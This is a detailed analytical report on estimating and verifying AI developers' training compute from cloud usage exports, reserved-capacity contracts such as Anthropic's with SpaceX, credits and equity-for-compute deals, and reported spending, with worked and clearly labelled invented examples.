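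The cost of the final training runs is the least certain part of Epoch AI's estimate. For GPT-4.5, the largest released model it includes, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. Multiplying these ranges gives 86 million to 396 million accelerator-hours, or 9.2 × 10^25 to 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP at 30 per cent utilisation. Microsoft's usage records could replace the ranges for chips and days with a count of hours, but OpenAI would still have to say which hours went to GPT-4.5.

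Two smaller Chinese developers resemble OpenAI in this respect. Denain and Wu used the companies' stock-market filings to estimate that final runs took 22.6 per cent of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding video models, MiniMax's share is about 12 per cent.

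These are shares of spending, and the final runs' shares of FLOP are probably higher. Denain and Wu expect experiments to have lower utilisation than final runs because they involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Even so, a checker who attributed the entire research bill to the released models would overstate their combined compute several times over, and would overstate any single model's compute by even more if the whole bill were attributed to it.

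DeepSeek's own figures for DeepSeek-V3 have the same gap. The company reported 2.788 million H800-hours for the model, of which 119,000 went to teaching it to handle longer texts, 5,000 to post-training, and the rest to pre-training. At $2 an hour, it put the cost at $5.6 million. It said this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but much of the later discussion omitted that qualification.

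The training cluster had 2,048 H800s, so the published hours amount to about 57 days of use. If DeepSeek had rented those chips for a full year, the provider would have recorded 17.9 million accelerator-hours, more than six times the published total. Both totals could be correct, because the provider's would also include rented hours that the published total leaves out.

### Which hours should count?

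The Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving out discarded versions and branches of a model, because the final model does not explicitly contain what developers learned from them. Erben and colleagues agree, and compare such experiments to earlier published research, which also helps a developer but is not part of the model's training. On this view, an accelerator-hour counts if it changed the final model's weights.

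Under the European Commission's broader principle, developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. They must include the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including rejected samples. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

But the Commission lets developers leave out the compute used for exploratory research that helps only through what people learn from it, for failed experiments with synthetic data, and for safety tests and other evaluations. They may also leave out the training of a "parent" model whose abilities they transfer to a smaller one (distillation), and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning.

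Critics of narrow counting argue that exclusions like these are loopholes, because developers can arrange their work so that much of it falls outside the total. Distillation is the clearest example. A company could use 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train an unreleased parent model, then 8 × 10^24 to train a smaller model that learns from it. Under the Commission's guidelines, the smaller model's figure stays below 10^25, although much of its ability comes from the larger run. The critics would count all the upstream work, except what went into existing open resources, and require developers to itemise it.

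The invented account below divides the 100 million H100-hours among four kinds of work.

| Work | Hours | Utilisation | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training | 60 million | 40% | 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Reinforcement learning on the final model | 10 million | 10% | 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Generating private synthetic data | 10 million | 10% | 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Experiments and discarded branches | 20 million | 20% | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP |

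Counting only the work that changed the final model's parameters gives 8.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's rules also count generating the synthetic data, which brings the total to 9.3 × 10^25. Adding the experiments brings it to 1.07 × 10^26, which would be above the American threshold. The differences are modest because the invented developer spent most of its hours on the final run. If it had spent 10 million hours on the final run and 90 million on experiments, closer to OpenAI's proportions in 2024, the broadest total would be more than five times the narrowest.

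The narrow rule fits the existing thresholds better. The American state laws refer to the original training run and later modifications, and do not mention experiments. A broad count that included experiments would push more models over the current thresholds, so lawmakers would probably have to raise them. It would also need a way to divide the compute for research that benefits several models. If one experiment improves three models, counting it in full for each would count the same compute three times, and any way of splitting it would be somewhat arbitrary.

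However, the broad rule is easier to check from cloud records. The provider's total already includes experiments and failed runs, so the checker mainly has to subtract the hours spent serving users. Under the narrow rule, the checker has to separate the final run from all other research, which requires information that isn't in the bill.

Itemising would help under either rule. Even if a developer could leave experiments out of the figure it compares with a threshold, it could be required to list their hours. The checker could then add up the listed hours and compare them with the provider's total. If the developer listed 80 million hours and the provider had recorded 100 million, the checker would know to ask about the other 20 million. A matching total would be weaker evidence, because a developer could move hours from the final run to the line for experiments without changing the sum.

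## What does a reserved-capacity contract say about actual use?

The accelerator-hours in the calculations so far came from usage exports, which have a row for each machine. Developers that rent whole clusters for years often pay a fixed monthly fee, and their bills may not list any hours. How much a checker can learn about use therefore depends on the kind of contract, and the differences are clearest when some of the chips are idle.

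### Four ways to rent

With on-demand rental, the provider charges from when the customer starts a machine until they stop it. A stopped machine costs little or nothing, so the customer has a reason to stop it when the work is done. Billed hours therefore match hours of real work more closely than under any other contract, although the provider charges the same for a machine left idle over a weekend as for a busy one.

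A customer can also book a fixed number of machines for a few days or months. AWS's Capacity Blocks for ML work this way, and the customer pays for the whole block in advance. Idle machines don't lower the price, but AWS's billing export can label their hours as unused.

Commitment discounts usually run for one to three years, and the customer pays for any shortfall against the amount it promised. A spending commitment often covers many types of machine, so a developer could meet one using only ordinary servers and no accelerators.

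The largest contracts run for several years and are take-or-pay, meaning the customer pays for the capacity even if it doesn't use it. The provider sets aside a whole cluster and charges the same fee for an idle month as for a month of training.

Suppose the hypothetical developer with 10,000 accelerators shuts down half of them for a 30-day month. Running the full cluster would provide 7.2 million accelerator-hours in that time.

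| Contract | What the month's bill shows |
|---|---|
| On-demand | 3.6 million accelerator-hours |
| Short reserved block | 3.6 million hours used and 3.6 million unused, if the provider labels them |
| Commitment with a discount | 3.6 million hours used, plus a charge for any shortfall |
| Take-or-pay | The full fee, possibly with no hours |

If the developer had left the idle half switched on, the first three bills would show 7.2 million hours of use.

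### What CoreWeave's accounts show

CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud, sells most of its capacity under multi-year take-or-pay contracts. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, put the typical length at four to five years, according to Constellation Research's *CoreWeave tops $5 billion in revenue for 2025*. As a publicly traded company, CoreWeave has to publish accounts, which contain two figures that a checker might mistake for evidence of use.

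CoreWeave's backlog is the revenue it expects to earn from contracts its customers have already signed. It reported a backlog of $66.8 billion at the end of 2025, conditional on delivering the capacity. None of that money is for computing that has already taken place. The backlog jumps when customers sign contracts, long before they can use the chips. Fortune (2025) reported in November that it had nearly doubled in one quarter, from $30 billion to $55.6 billion, after deals with Meta, OpenAI and the French start-up Poolside.

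The other figure, revenue, is closer to use because it depends on delivery. CoreWeave told analysts that capacity it switched on at the end of 2025 would generate revenue only in 2026. But under a take-or-pay contract, a provider normally earns revenue by making the chips available, so a quarter's revenue would be the same even if the customer had left them idle.

It can also be hard to tell which developer a provider's revenue comes from. When CoreWeave filed to go public, it disclosed that 62 per cent of its 2024 revenue came from Microsoft and another 15 per cent from an unnamed company (Fortune, March 2025). An outsider couldn't link the unnamed company's payments to any developer, and Microsoft could have let others use the chips it rented.

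CoreWeave named OpenAI in a later filing, which is quoted on the wiki page *Primary documents*. Under an agreement signed in March 2025, OpenAI committed to pay up to about $11.9 billion through October 2030. Spread evenly over those 68 months, that is about $175 million a month. If the capacity arrived only in January 2026, it would be about $205 million a month over the remaining 58. The total doesn't show which monthly figure is closer, or how many chips the money buys.

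US securities rules also allow companies to black out terms of a filed contract, which can include prices and quantities, if the terms are immaterial to investors and the company treats them as confidential. Anthropic's share-sale filing of October 2026 leaves out the total of its computing commitments. Reuters had seen an earlier, confidential version, in which Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade. About 80 per cent of that was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. If that share is right, Anthropic would owe most of the money however little of the computing it used.

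### SpaceX and Anthropic

The best-documented reserved-capacity contract is between Anthropic and SpaceX, which acquired the Colossus data centres in Memphis when it merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026. SpaceX described the contract in its S-1, the registration statement that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. The S-1 was published on 20 May 2026, and Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduced the relevant passage. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at Colossus and Colossus II, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while SpaceX brought the capacity online. Either company could leave with 90 days' notice.

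Anthropic would pay about $45 billion if the agreement ran to the end, but it was committed to far less. In a revised S-1, SpaceX added that neither side could give notice during the first three months, which made the minimum term about six months and the minimum payment at most $7.5 billion. A checker who counted the full $45 billion as computing that Anthropic had bought would include years that either company could still cancel.

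SpaceX did not publish the agreements. When SEC staff asked whether it had considered filing them, SpaceX replied that it had signed them in the ordinary course of business and did not substantially depend on them. It argued that it could easily rent the chips to someone else and that either side could leave at short notice. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a financial newsletter, describes this exchange and compares SpaceX's account of the deal with Anthropic's.

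By October, the terms had changed. Anthropic disclosed in its own S-1 that it had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion under agreements extending into 2029. It would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered everything, which Anthropic expected in December. The companies cannot give notice of termination until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. If both agreements ended as early as possible, Anthropic would pay at most $18.6 billion for the six months from December to May, less than a sixth of the $120.5 billion maximum.

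SpaceX's accounts show that an unnamed "Customer B" supplied 34.5 per cent of its third-quarter revenue, and Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, citing a person familiar with the matter, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that this share comes to about $1.68 billion a month, between the June and October rates, as one would expect while SpaceX was still adding chips.

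These payments don't show that Anthropic trained anything at Colossus. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* covered the addition of chips from the second site, and Anthropic's compute chief, Tom Brown, reportedly said the capacity was for inference. Anthropic also promised customers higher usage limits when it announced the deal, which is consistent with using the capacity for inference.

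The hardware at Colossus 1 is also consistent with running finished models rather than training new ones. *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* (Tom's Hardware) explains that the site contains several generations of chip, which makes it awkward to use for one large training run. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres. Separate copies of a finished model can run on mixed chips more easily because they don't have to be synchronised.

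However, a developer's plan to use chips for inference is weak evidence about its training as a whole. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic runs all its work on one pool of computing and has not published its method for dividing the pool between training, research and serving customers. Serving customers took about 27 per cent of its $8.9 billion computing and infrastructure bill in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic moved inference to Colossus, it could train on the chips this freed at Amazon or Google. The SpaceX bill would then reflect no training, even though the deal had made more training possible.

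### From the fee to a number of chips

A checker would need the price per GPU-hour to work backwards from the fee to the hours. In May, nobody outside the two companies could calculate that price, because the $1.25 billion monthly fee covered part of Colossus II as well as Colossus 1, and SpaceX had not disclosed how large that part was. Spread over Colossus 1 alone, which has roughly 220,000 GPUs, the fee comes to about $7.80 per GPU-hour in an average month of 730 hours.

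The revised S-1 put the total at approximately 325,000 GPUs across the two sites, which lowers the price to $5.27 per GPU-hour. This is still a price for availability. If Anthropic had run only half the chips, its invoice would have been the same, and it would have paid $10.54 per GPU-hour used.

Estimating the number of chips from a market price works less well. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses a median price of $1.95 per H100-hour for Anthropic's rentals in 2024. At an assumed price of $2, the SpaceX fee would pay for about 856,000 H100-equivalents. This unit converts a mix of chips into the number of H100s with the same peak throughput.

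To compare that with the real sites, a checker has to know which chips they contain. *SpaceX*, from the investment newsletter robonomics, assumes 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s at Colossus 1, and another 95,000 GB200-generation chips from Colossus II. An H200 has the same peak performance as an H100, and Epoch AI counts a GB200 as 2.53 H100s.

| | GPUs | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
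| Colossus 1, assumed mix | 230,000 | 276,000 |
| Anthropic's share of Colossus II, assumed | 95,000 | 240,000 |
| Both sites | 325,000 | 516,000 |
| Implied by the fee at $2 an hour | – | 856,000 |

The estimate from the fee is three times the size of Colossus 1 and still 66 per cent too high when the chips from Colossus II are included. On the assumed mix, Anthropic was paying about $3.30 per H100-equivalent-hour, more than the $2 used in the estimate. A price of $2 was reasonable for 2024, but SpaceX was renting out a lot of capacity at short notice in a year when AI companies didn't have enough chips.

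Even an accurate chip count leaves a wide range for training compute. If Anthropic used all 516,000 H100-equivalents for inference, the training compute was zero. If it could have run every chip on training at its 16-bit peak for a month, the total would have been 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. That maximum is thirteen times the American threshold, so it can't rule out a run above the threshold. At 35 per cent utilisation, a single run across both sites would pass 10^26 FLOP in about six and a half days, although the mixed hardware makes such a run unlikely.

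### Google pays twice as much per chip

In June 2026, SpaceX disclosed a second agreement, under which Google would pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs. That is about $11.50 per GPU-hour, more than twice what Anthropic was paying at the time.

Much of the difference probably comes from the chips. robonomics assumes that Google's are mainly GB200s and the slightly newer GB300s, since Colossus II contains those. Counting each as 2.53 H100s brings Google's price down to about $4.50 per H100-equivalent-hour, still 37 per cent more than Anthropic's. The rest could reflect the processors and memory in the package, the dates, or bargaining, and the public terms don't show which.

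A checker could try to use two known prices from the same supplier to estimate how many GPUs Anthropic's new rate of $3.1 billion a month buys. The estimate is about 806,000 at Anthropic's June price and about 371,000 at Google's price.

Such estimates are easy to get wrong. Reflection AI, a third SpaceX customer, agreed to pay $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029, or $6.3 billion in total. The newsletter robonomics estimated that this buys 140 to 250 megawatts, based on the yearly revenue per gigawatt from the other two deals. However, it appears to have divided the $6.3 billion total by those yearly rates. Reflection AI's yearly payments of $1.8 billion would buy about 40 to 70 megawatts.

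Google, like Anthropic, said it was renting the chips to serve customers. Techzine's *Google to pay SpaceX $920M every month for xAI compute* reports that a spokesperson called the agreement "bridge capacity" for Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI service for businesses. Here too, Google would pay the same fee if it used the chips for training.

The delivery term in the Google agreement is more useful to a checker than the price, because it gave both companies a reason to count the GPUs. SpaceX had to deliver them by 30 September. If it fell short, Google could end the agreement or, after a month's grace, keep the GPUs that had arrived and pay less, as Engadget's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month* explains. Techzine describes the lower fee as proportional to the number of GPUs.

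### Why a month's payment and a month's hours differ

Large clusters are usually delivered in stages. Suppose the invented provider delivers 2,500 of the 10,000 accelerators on the first day of a 30-day month and another 2,500 every ten days after that. The customer receives 3.6 million accelerator-hours that month, half of what it would receive if all 10,000 were available from the first day. A checker could infer from a reduced fee during the ramp-up that some chips were missing, but the fee need not fall in proportion to the number missing. SpaceX did not disclose how much Anthropic paid in May and June, or how many GPUs it had.

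Outages cause smaller differences. Many contracts promise that the machines will be available for a certain share of each month, and deduct a service credit from the customer's bill when availability falls short. Credits often come in steps. If the invented contract gives a 10 per cent credit whenever availability is between 95 and 99 per cent, the same credit could mean that the customer lost anywhere from 72,000 to 360,000 accelerator-hours. A checker who assumed that a 10 per cent credit meant 10 per cent fewer hours would subtract 720,000.

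Providers also replace machines that fail. If the provider swaps 300 of the developer's 1,250 machines during the contract, the records will contain 1,550 machine identifiers, and a checker who multiplied that number by the length of the contract would overstate the hours by 24 per cent. A replacement may be a newer model. Replacing an H100 with a GB200 adds no accelerator-hours but multiplies the peak throughput of that position by 2.53.

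When a developer prepays, the payment and the computing it buys fall in different months. The invented developer's contract costs $60 million for up to 24 million accelerator-hours, or $2.50 each. If the developer pays $12 million on signing, two months before the first chip arrives, a checker who divides that payment by the hourly price will infer 4.8 million hours of computing before any took place. The remaining $48 million is spread over the contract's 100 days, so the same calculation will understate the hours used in that period by 20 per cent. Adding up the payments for the whole contract removes this error, but a checker who has only one year's payments may not be able to do that.

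### Records of delivery and assignment

Providers and their customers also keep records that describe chips instead of money. For a large contract, they often sign a master agreement with the general terms, then an order form for each block of capacity. An order form typically lists the model and number of chips, the site, the planned delivery date and the length of the term. A checker can use those details to calculate the maximum number of chip-hours and the chips' peak throughput without assuming a price.

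Delivery and acceptance records show the actual dates rather than the planned ones. A customer usually tests whether a cluster's machines work and can communicate at the promised speed before accepting it. Payment often starts on acceptance, so the provider wants an early date and the customer has a reason to refuse acceptance until the cluster works. A date that both have signed is therefore better evidence than one that either chose alone. If the records showed that 2,500 of the invented developer's accelerators arrived 33 days late, that delay would account for nearly all of the gap of two million hours between its reserved and allocated capacity.

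The most detailed record is the provider's node assignment log, which lists which machine, or node, each customer had and when. The invented log below covers one eight-GPU position in the cluster for September.

| Machine | Assigned | Released | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-017 | 1 September, 00:00 | 11 September, 00:00 (failed) | 1,920 |
| A-902 | 11 September, 06:00 | 1 October, 00:00 | 3,792 |

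The position supplied 5,712 accelerator-hours, 48 fewer than the 5,760 in a full month, because its eight GPUs were unavailable for the six hours it took to replace the failed machine. The log also shows that the two identifiers belong to machines that ran one after the other, so a checker wouldn't count them as 16 GPUs running at once. If the log includes the chip model, the checker can use the correct peak for each period.

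Like the "Used" label in an export, an assignment only shows that the customer had the machine, so the hours in the log are an upper limit on the hours of training. But a log can lower that limit considerably when chips arrive late or fail often, and unlike the monthly fee, it doesn't change when the companies renegotiate the price. At Colossus, an order form and an assignment log would replace the assumed mixture of H100s, H200s and GB200s used in the estimate of 516,000 H100-equivalents.

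## How do credits and equity-for-compute deals obscure usage?

Credits and equity deals can let a developer obtain computing without a cash payment. A take-or-pay fee does record money paid for capacity, though it may not show how much the developer used. Cloud credits are prepaid or donated spending power that a customer can use only with the provider that issued them. In an equity-for-compute deal, a provider or chip maker invests in a developer that commits to buy its computing, or accepts the developer's shares as payment. Someone who estimates computing from cash payments can miss what the developer obtained with credits or shares, or count the same money twice as it moves between the companies.

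### One million hours, three invoices

Suppose the invented developer uses one million H100-hours in a month, at a list price of $6.25 an hour. The table shows what it would owe at full price, with credits, and with a 60 per cent discount.

| How the developer pays | Hours in the usage export | Cost at list price | Amount due | Amount due divided by list price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full price | 1 million | $6.25 million | $6.25 million | 1 million hours |
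| Credits | 1 million | $6.25 million | $0 | 0 hours |
| 60 per cent discount | 1 million | $6.25 million | $2.5 million | 400,000 hours |

If the developer spent every hour on training at 40 per cent utilisation, the training compute would be 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP in all three cases. A checker working from the invoice would get the right number of hours only in the case where the developer paid full price.

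A checker who learns the discount can correct the last row. To correct for the credits, the checker needs to know both how many dollars of credit the developer used and the price at which the provider applied them. At the discounted rate of $2.50 an hour, $6.25 million of credits would buy 2.5 million hours instead of one million.

### Where the money and shares go

In the simplest arrangement, a provider donates credits to a start-up or research group, often hoping to win a customer, and receives no money or shares in return. The grant is only an upper limit on what the recipient used. A developer that receives $10 million of credits and lets $4 million expire has used $6 million of services, and some of that may have been storage rather than accelerators.

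A provider can also pay for shares partly in credits. Suppose it announces a $100 million investment, with $40 million in cash and $60 million in credits. The developer issues $100 million of shares but receives only $40 million in cash, and its invoices may be zero until the credits run out. The credits would buy 9.6 million accelerator-hours at the list price or 24 million at $2.50 each. Adding $60 million of computing to the $100 million investment would count the credits twice.

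If the provider invests the whole $100 million in cash and the developer commits to spend $80 million of it on the provider's cloud, the developer pays its invoices in cash, so they are as good a guide to the computing hours it used as any other customer's. The headline figures are more misleading, because the investment and the commitment add up to $180 million, while the developer ends up with $20 million in cash and $80 million of computing. The investment may also arrive years before the developer uses the computing.

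A developer can pay for compute entirely in shares. It might give a provider $2.5 million of its shares for one million accelerator-hours, or $2.50 an hour. If the shares double in value before the provider delivers the hours, a checker who divides the new value by $2.50 will get two million hours.

Shares can also go from the supplier to the customer, usually as warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price. In October 2025, AMD announced that it had issued OpenAI a warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares, which vests in stages as OpenAI's purchases grow from one gigawatt of AMD chips to six. A warrant like this works as a rebate. A developer that pays $100 million for chips and receives warrants worth $30 million has a net cost of $70 million for $100 million worth of chips.

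The stages of AMD's warrant could help a checker because the first vests only when OpenAI deploys the first gigawatt. However, vesting also depends on AMD's share price, so an unvested stage does not prove that the chips are missing.

### The FTC's study of three partnerships

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to provide information about their partnerships. It acted under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand documents and written answers for a study even without a specific law-enforcement purpose. The companies had to hand over their agreements, including any side letters, and internal documents on subjects such as strategy, exclusivity and pricing. They sent information until September 2024. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025)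 sets out what the agency's technology staff learned, with confidential details redacted or aggregated.

None of the five requests in the orders covered how many accelerator-hours a developer had used. The staff report is therefore good evidence about the terms of these deals but can't be used to confirm a training-compute figure. It gives the following amounts, which come from public reports rather than the confidential documents.

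| Partnership | Investment in the developer | Developer's commitment to spend on the provider's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, before any commitment linked to Amazon's latest $4 billion |
| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Some of the money in the investment column had been committed but not paid. The Microsoft figure includes $13 billion that Microsoft reported in a securities filing as "total funding commitments", and the Google figure includes an agreement to invest "up to" $2 billion. When the FTC published the report, it described the three partnerships as including more than $20 billion of "cumulative financial investment", which sounds more like money already paid than the wording in the underlying sources does.

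The staff found that the partnerships required developers to spend a large part of the provider's investment on that provider's cloud, and called this "circular spending". They wrote that, to a significant extent, the provider was in effect investing by supplying computing. Developers could use the committed money for training, inference or storage. For example, Anthropic's 2023 agreement with Amazon reportedly required it to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, but it could have met that requirement without training any models there.

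One company had said publicly that its investment and its cloud contract were separate and that different teams had negotiated them. But the internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw a link, and one provider listed the opportunity for a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Amazon still says its investment in Anthropic is separate from the commercial relationship (Fortune, 2026).

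Who is right matters to a checker because it affects how well the price of computing can be used to estimate usage. If a provider negotiates the shares and the computing together, it can charge less for the computing in return for cheaper shares. The hourly price would then partly reflect the share deal, so dividing a bill by that price would give a less reliable estimate of hours used than it would for an ordinary customer.

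Some discounts for AI partners were "significantly larger" than certain discounts providers advertised publicly. The report doesn't give the partners' rates, but the advertised discounts were already large, with Google offering about 56 per cent off some GPU machines to customers who committed for three years. The staff did not study the discounts other big customers negotiated privately, so they could not tell whether the partners' prices were unusual. Their summary of findings covers commitments and discounts but not credits, so it is little help in working out how much of an investment a provider paid in credits.

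The discounts may also affect how busy the chips are. One provider wrote in an internal document that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce GPUs, and it referred to "hoarding behavior". If customers keep discounted chips in case they need them later, a large allocation is weaker evidence of a large training run.

### Announced, paid and delivered

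The deals have since become much larger, and the headline figures still combine money paid with money promised. The Next Web's *Amazon’s best quarter in years* puts Amazon's commitment to Anthropic at up to $25 billion. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* (2026), citing Amazon's quarterly filing, reports that Amazon invested $10 billion between April and June 2026.

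Amazon announced that, under the deal, Anthropic would secure Amazon chips needing up to five gigawatts of electrical power. Anthropic's share-sale filing commits it to buy at least $110 billion of computing from Amazon in the coming years, according to Globes' *דוחות אמזון מאכזבים; המניה נופלת במסחר המאוחר* (2026). Both figures describe future capacity, and neither shows how many chips Anthropic has received.

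The value of Amazon's stake is an even worse guide to usage. Amazon said in April that its $8 billion investment was worth more than $70 billion, and Globes gives a value of about $190 billion for its stake at the end of June. Amazon's first-quarter profit included a $16.8 billion gain on its Anthropic investment. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) quotes a filing that attributes $12.3 billion of this gain to a higher price for Anthropic's shares, and the remaining $4.5 billion matches a gain from converting loan notes into shares. The gain is a change in the recorded value of an investment Amazon already held. Anthropic did not receive that money, and the amount is unrelated to how much computing it used.

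In April 2026, Google also promised Anthropic another $40 billion, about sixteen times the total in the FTC's table. As with Amazon, the announcement is not evidence that Google had paid the money or that Anthropic had used any computing in return.

#### OpenAI's $110 billion round

The total for OpenAI's February 2026 financing included both initial and conditional commitments. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI had closed a $110 billion round, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. But only $15 billion of Amazon's money was an initial commitment, and the other $35 billion depended on conditions that the companies did not name.

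Briefly's *Amazon, Nvidia open their wallets to lock in OpenAI orders* describes $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion as contingent on OpenAI renting capacity and suggests that Nvidia's $30 billion has similar terms. If so, $65 billion of the $80 billion the two companies put into the round depended on OpenAI buying or deploying computing.

The public filing does not confirm even the Amazon part. According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), Amazon had to buy the first $15 billion of shares on 31 March, subject to closing conditions. It must buy the other $35 billion when OpenAI either meets "specified milestones" or lists its shares in the United States, again subject to conditions. That obligation lapses at the end of 2028. Computing purchases may be among the conditions, but the filing's description doesn't mention them or identify the milestones, and Amazon left confidential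 passages out of the attached agreement.

Amazon can also buy the shares early, so a checker could not conclude from payment of the full $35 billion that OpenAI had used, or even received, any particular amount of computing.

The two companies also signed a cloud contract alongside the investment. Amazon announced that OpenAI would add $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion agreement and would use about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Amazon later reported in its results that this capacity would start in 2027. A checker who spread the $100 billion evenly would assign $12.5 billion to the first year, even though most or all of the Trainium chips would not yet have arrived.

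Nvidia's part of the round came with plans for three gigawatts of capacity for inference and two for training. According to Briefly, the necessary systems would ship only from the second half of 2026, so this split was a plan for machines that OpenAI did not yet have. Nvidia's plans for OpenAI had already changed once. It had earlier pledged to invest $100 billion, but the pledge was non-binding, according to reports summarised in Particle.news' *OpenAI Closes $110 Billion Round, Locking In Nvidia and Amazon Compute Deals*.

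Nvidia's money can also pass through a third company. In a filing quoted by Epoch AI, Nvidia said that "one AI research and deployment company" accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this is very likely OpenAI. If Nvidia invests in OpenAI, OpenAI pays a cloud provider, and the provider buys Nvidia's chips, the same dollars can appear as an investment, as cloud revenue and as chip revenue, even though they paid for only one set of chips.

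Fortune (2025) reported that investors worried such deals were circular, because OpenAI made no profit and could not yet afford the infrastructure its backers were providing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that revenue was growing steeply and that the company was betting on further growth. Circular spending can probably explain only part of the commitments. Even if Amazon invests its full $50 billion, that would cover only 36 per cent of the $138 billion in OpenAI's two agreements with AWS. The rest would have to come from customers, lenders or other investors.

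### Do the recorded hours survive?

Usage exports remain far more reliable than payments under these arrangements, because a provider normally records the quantity used before it applies credits or discounts. Google's billing export gives the cost of each piece of usage before credits and lists the credits in a separate field. AWS puts credits on separate rows, and the FOCUS format has a separate category for them. If the invented developer paid with credits, its export would still contain one million accelerator-hours, with a cost of $6.25 million and credits of minus $6.25 million.

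AWS labels ordinary usage "Usage", hours under some prepaid discounts "DiscountedUsage", and hours under a savings plan "SavingsPlanCoveredUsage". A checker who selected only rows marked "Usage" would miss the other two groups, which may include most of a large customer's hours.

As with prepaid hours, a dishonest developer could delete rows paid for with credits, along with the credits applied to them, without changing the invoice total. The provider's record of the credit balance would reveal the deletion. If the developer deleted 600,000 hours, the record would show $6.25 million of credits used, but the file would show only $2.5 million.

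The usage quantities in billing records are unreliable when the provider supplies computing outside its billing system. The FTC report describes a supercomputer that Microsoft built "in collaboration with and exclusively for OpenAI" as help beyond funding and discounts. A provider can meter such a machine as usual, but if it charges a fixed fee or accepts shares, the billing export may list no hours. A checker would then need the assignment log, which would come from a provider with a financial stake in the developer.

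Joint projects could leave a similar gap. The FTC staff found that at least one partnership let employees of one company work inside teams at the other, and that the partners planned to develop chips together. If a provider's engineers tested a new chip by training part of the developer's model in the provider's own account, the developer's export would not include those hours. The FTC report does not say this happened, but a checker who asks only for the developer's accounts could not tell whether it had.

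Hosted models are a better-documented exception. Microsoft, Amazon and Google run developers' finished models on their own clouds and sell access to them. Epoch AI explains that Anthropic pays for the computing behind these services and counts all the sales as revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the computing Microsoft used to host its models, and counted only 20 per cent of the sales as revenue. Since the two companies renegotiated in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of those sales.

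The same kind of work could therefore add hours to Anthropic's bills and none to OpenAI's. Epoch AI estimates that including or excluding it changes a developer's total computing by around 10 to 25 per cent. Because the work is inference, omitting it does not hide any training, but a checker would need to subtract those hours from Anthropic's bills to avoid overestimating its training.

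## How well does reported spending predict computing capacity?

Outsiders rarely see a developer's usage export. They usually have only a total for the year's spending, from a press report or a share-sale filing, that doesn't list hours, chips or providers. This is the weakest evidence, but an analyst can test it for OpenAI and Anthropic by comparing it with estimates of how much electrical power their chips could draw. In September 2026, Epoch AI used both spending and power to estimate how much computing capacity the two companies had.

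### From a year's spending to a number of chips

Epoch AI's spending method converts a payment rate into chips:

H100-equivalents = yearly spending rate ÷ (price per H100-equivalent-hour × 8,760)

There are 8,760 hours in a year. The method uses the spending rate at the end of the year because an annual total reflects average capacity, and a fast-growing developer ends the year with much more capacity than its average.

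The Information had reported that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. If spending had grown smoothly between the two years, it would have been running at about $4 billion a year when 2024 ended. Epoch AI thought the growth probably came somewhat later, so it used $3.58 billion, along with a price of $1.95 an hour:

$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 209,000 H100-equivalents

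Epoch AI is 90 per cent confident that the true number is between 145,000 and 298,000. Using the 2024 total of $2.5 billion instead of the year-end rate would have given an estimate of 146,000.

The price and the spending rate contribute about equally to the uncertainty in the capacity estimate. Raising only the price across Epoch AI's range, from $1.51 to $2.52, lowers the estimate from 271,000 to 162,000. Raising only the spending rate, from $2.73 billion to $4.47 billion, increases it from 160,000 to 262,000.

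Nobody outside the companies knows the price Anthropic paid for computing. The hourly price of a one-year H100 rental fell from about $3 in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024. Epoch AI assumed that Anthropic paid slightly less, because it had long contracts and rented cheaper chips designed by Amazon and Google. But the bill may also include services other than chips, which would raise the effective price.

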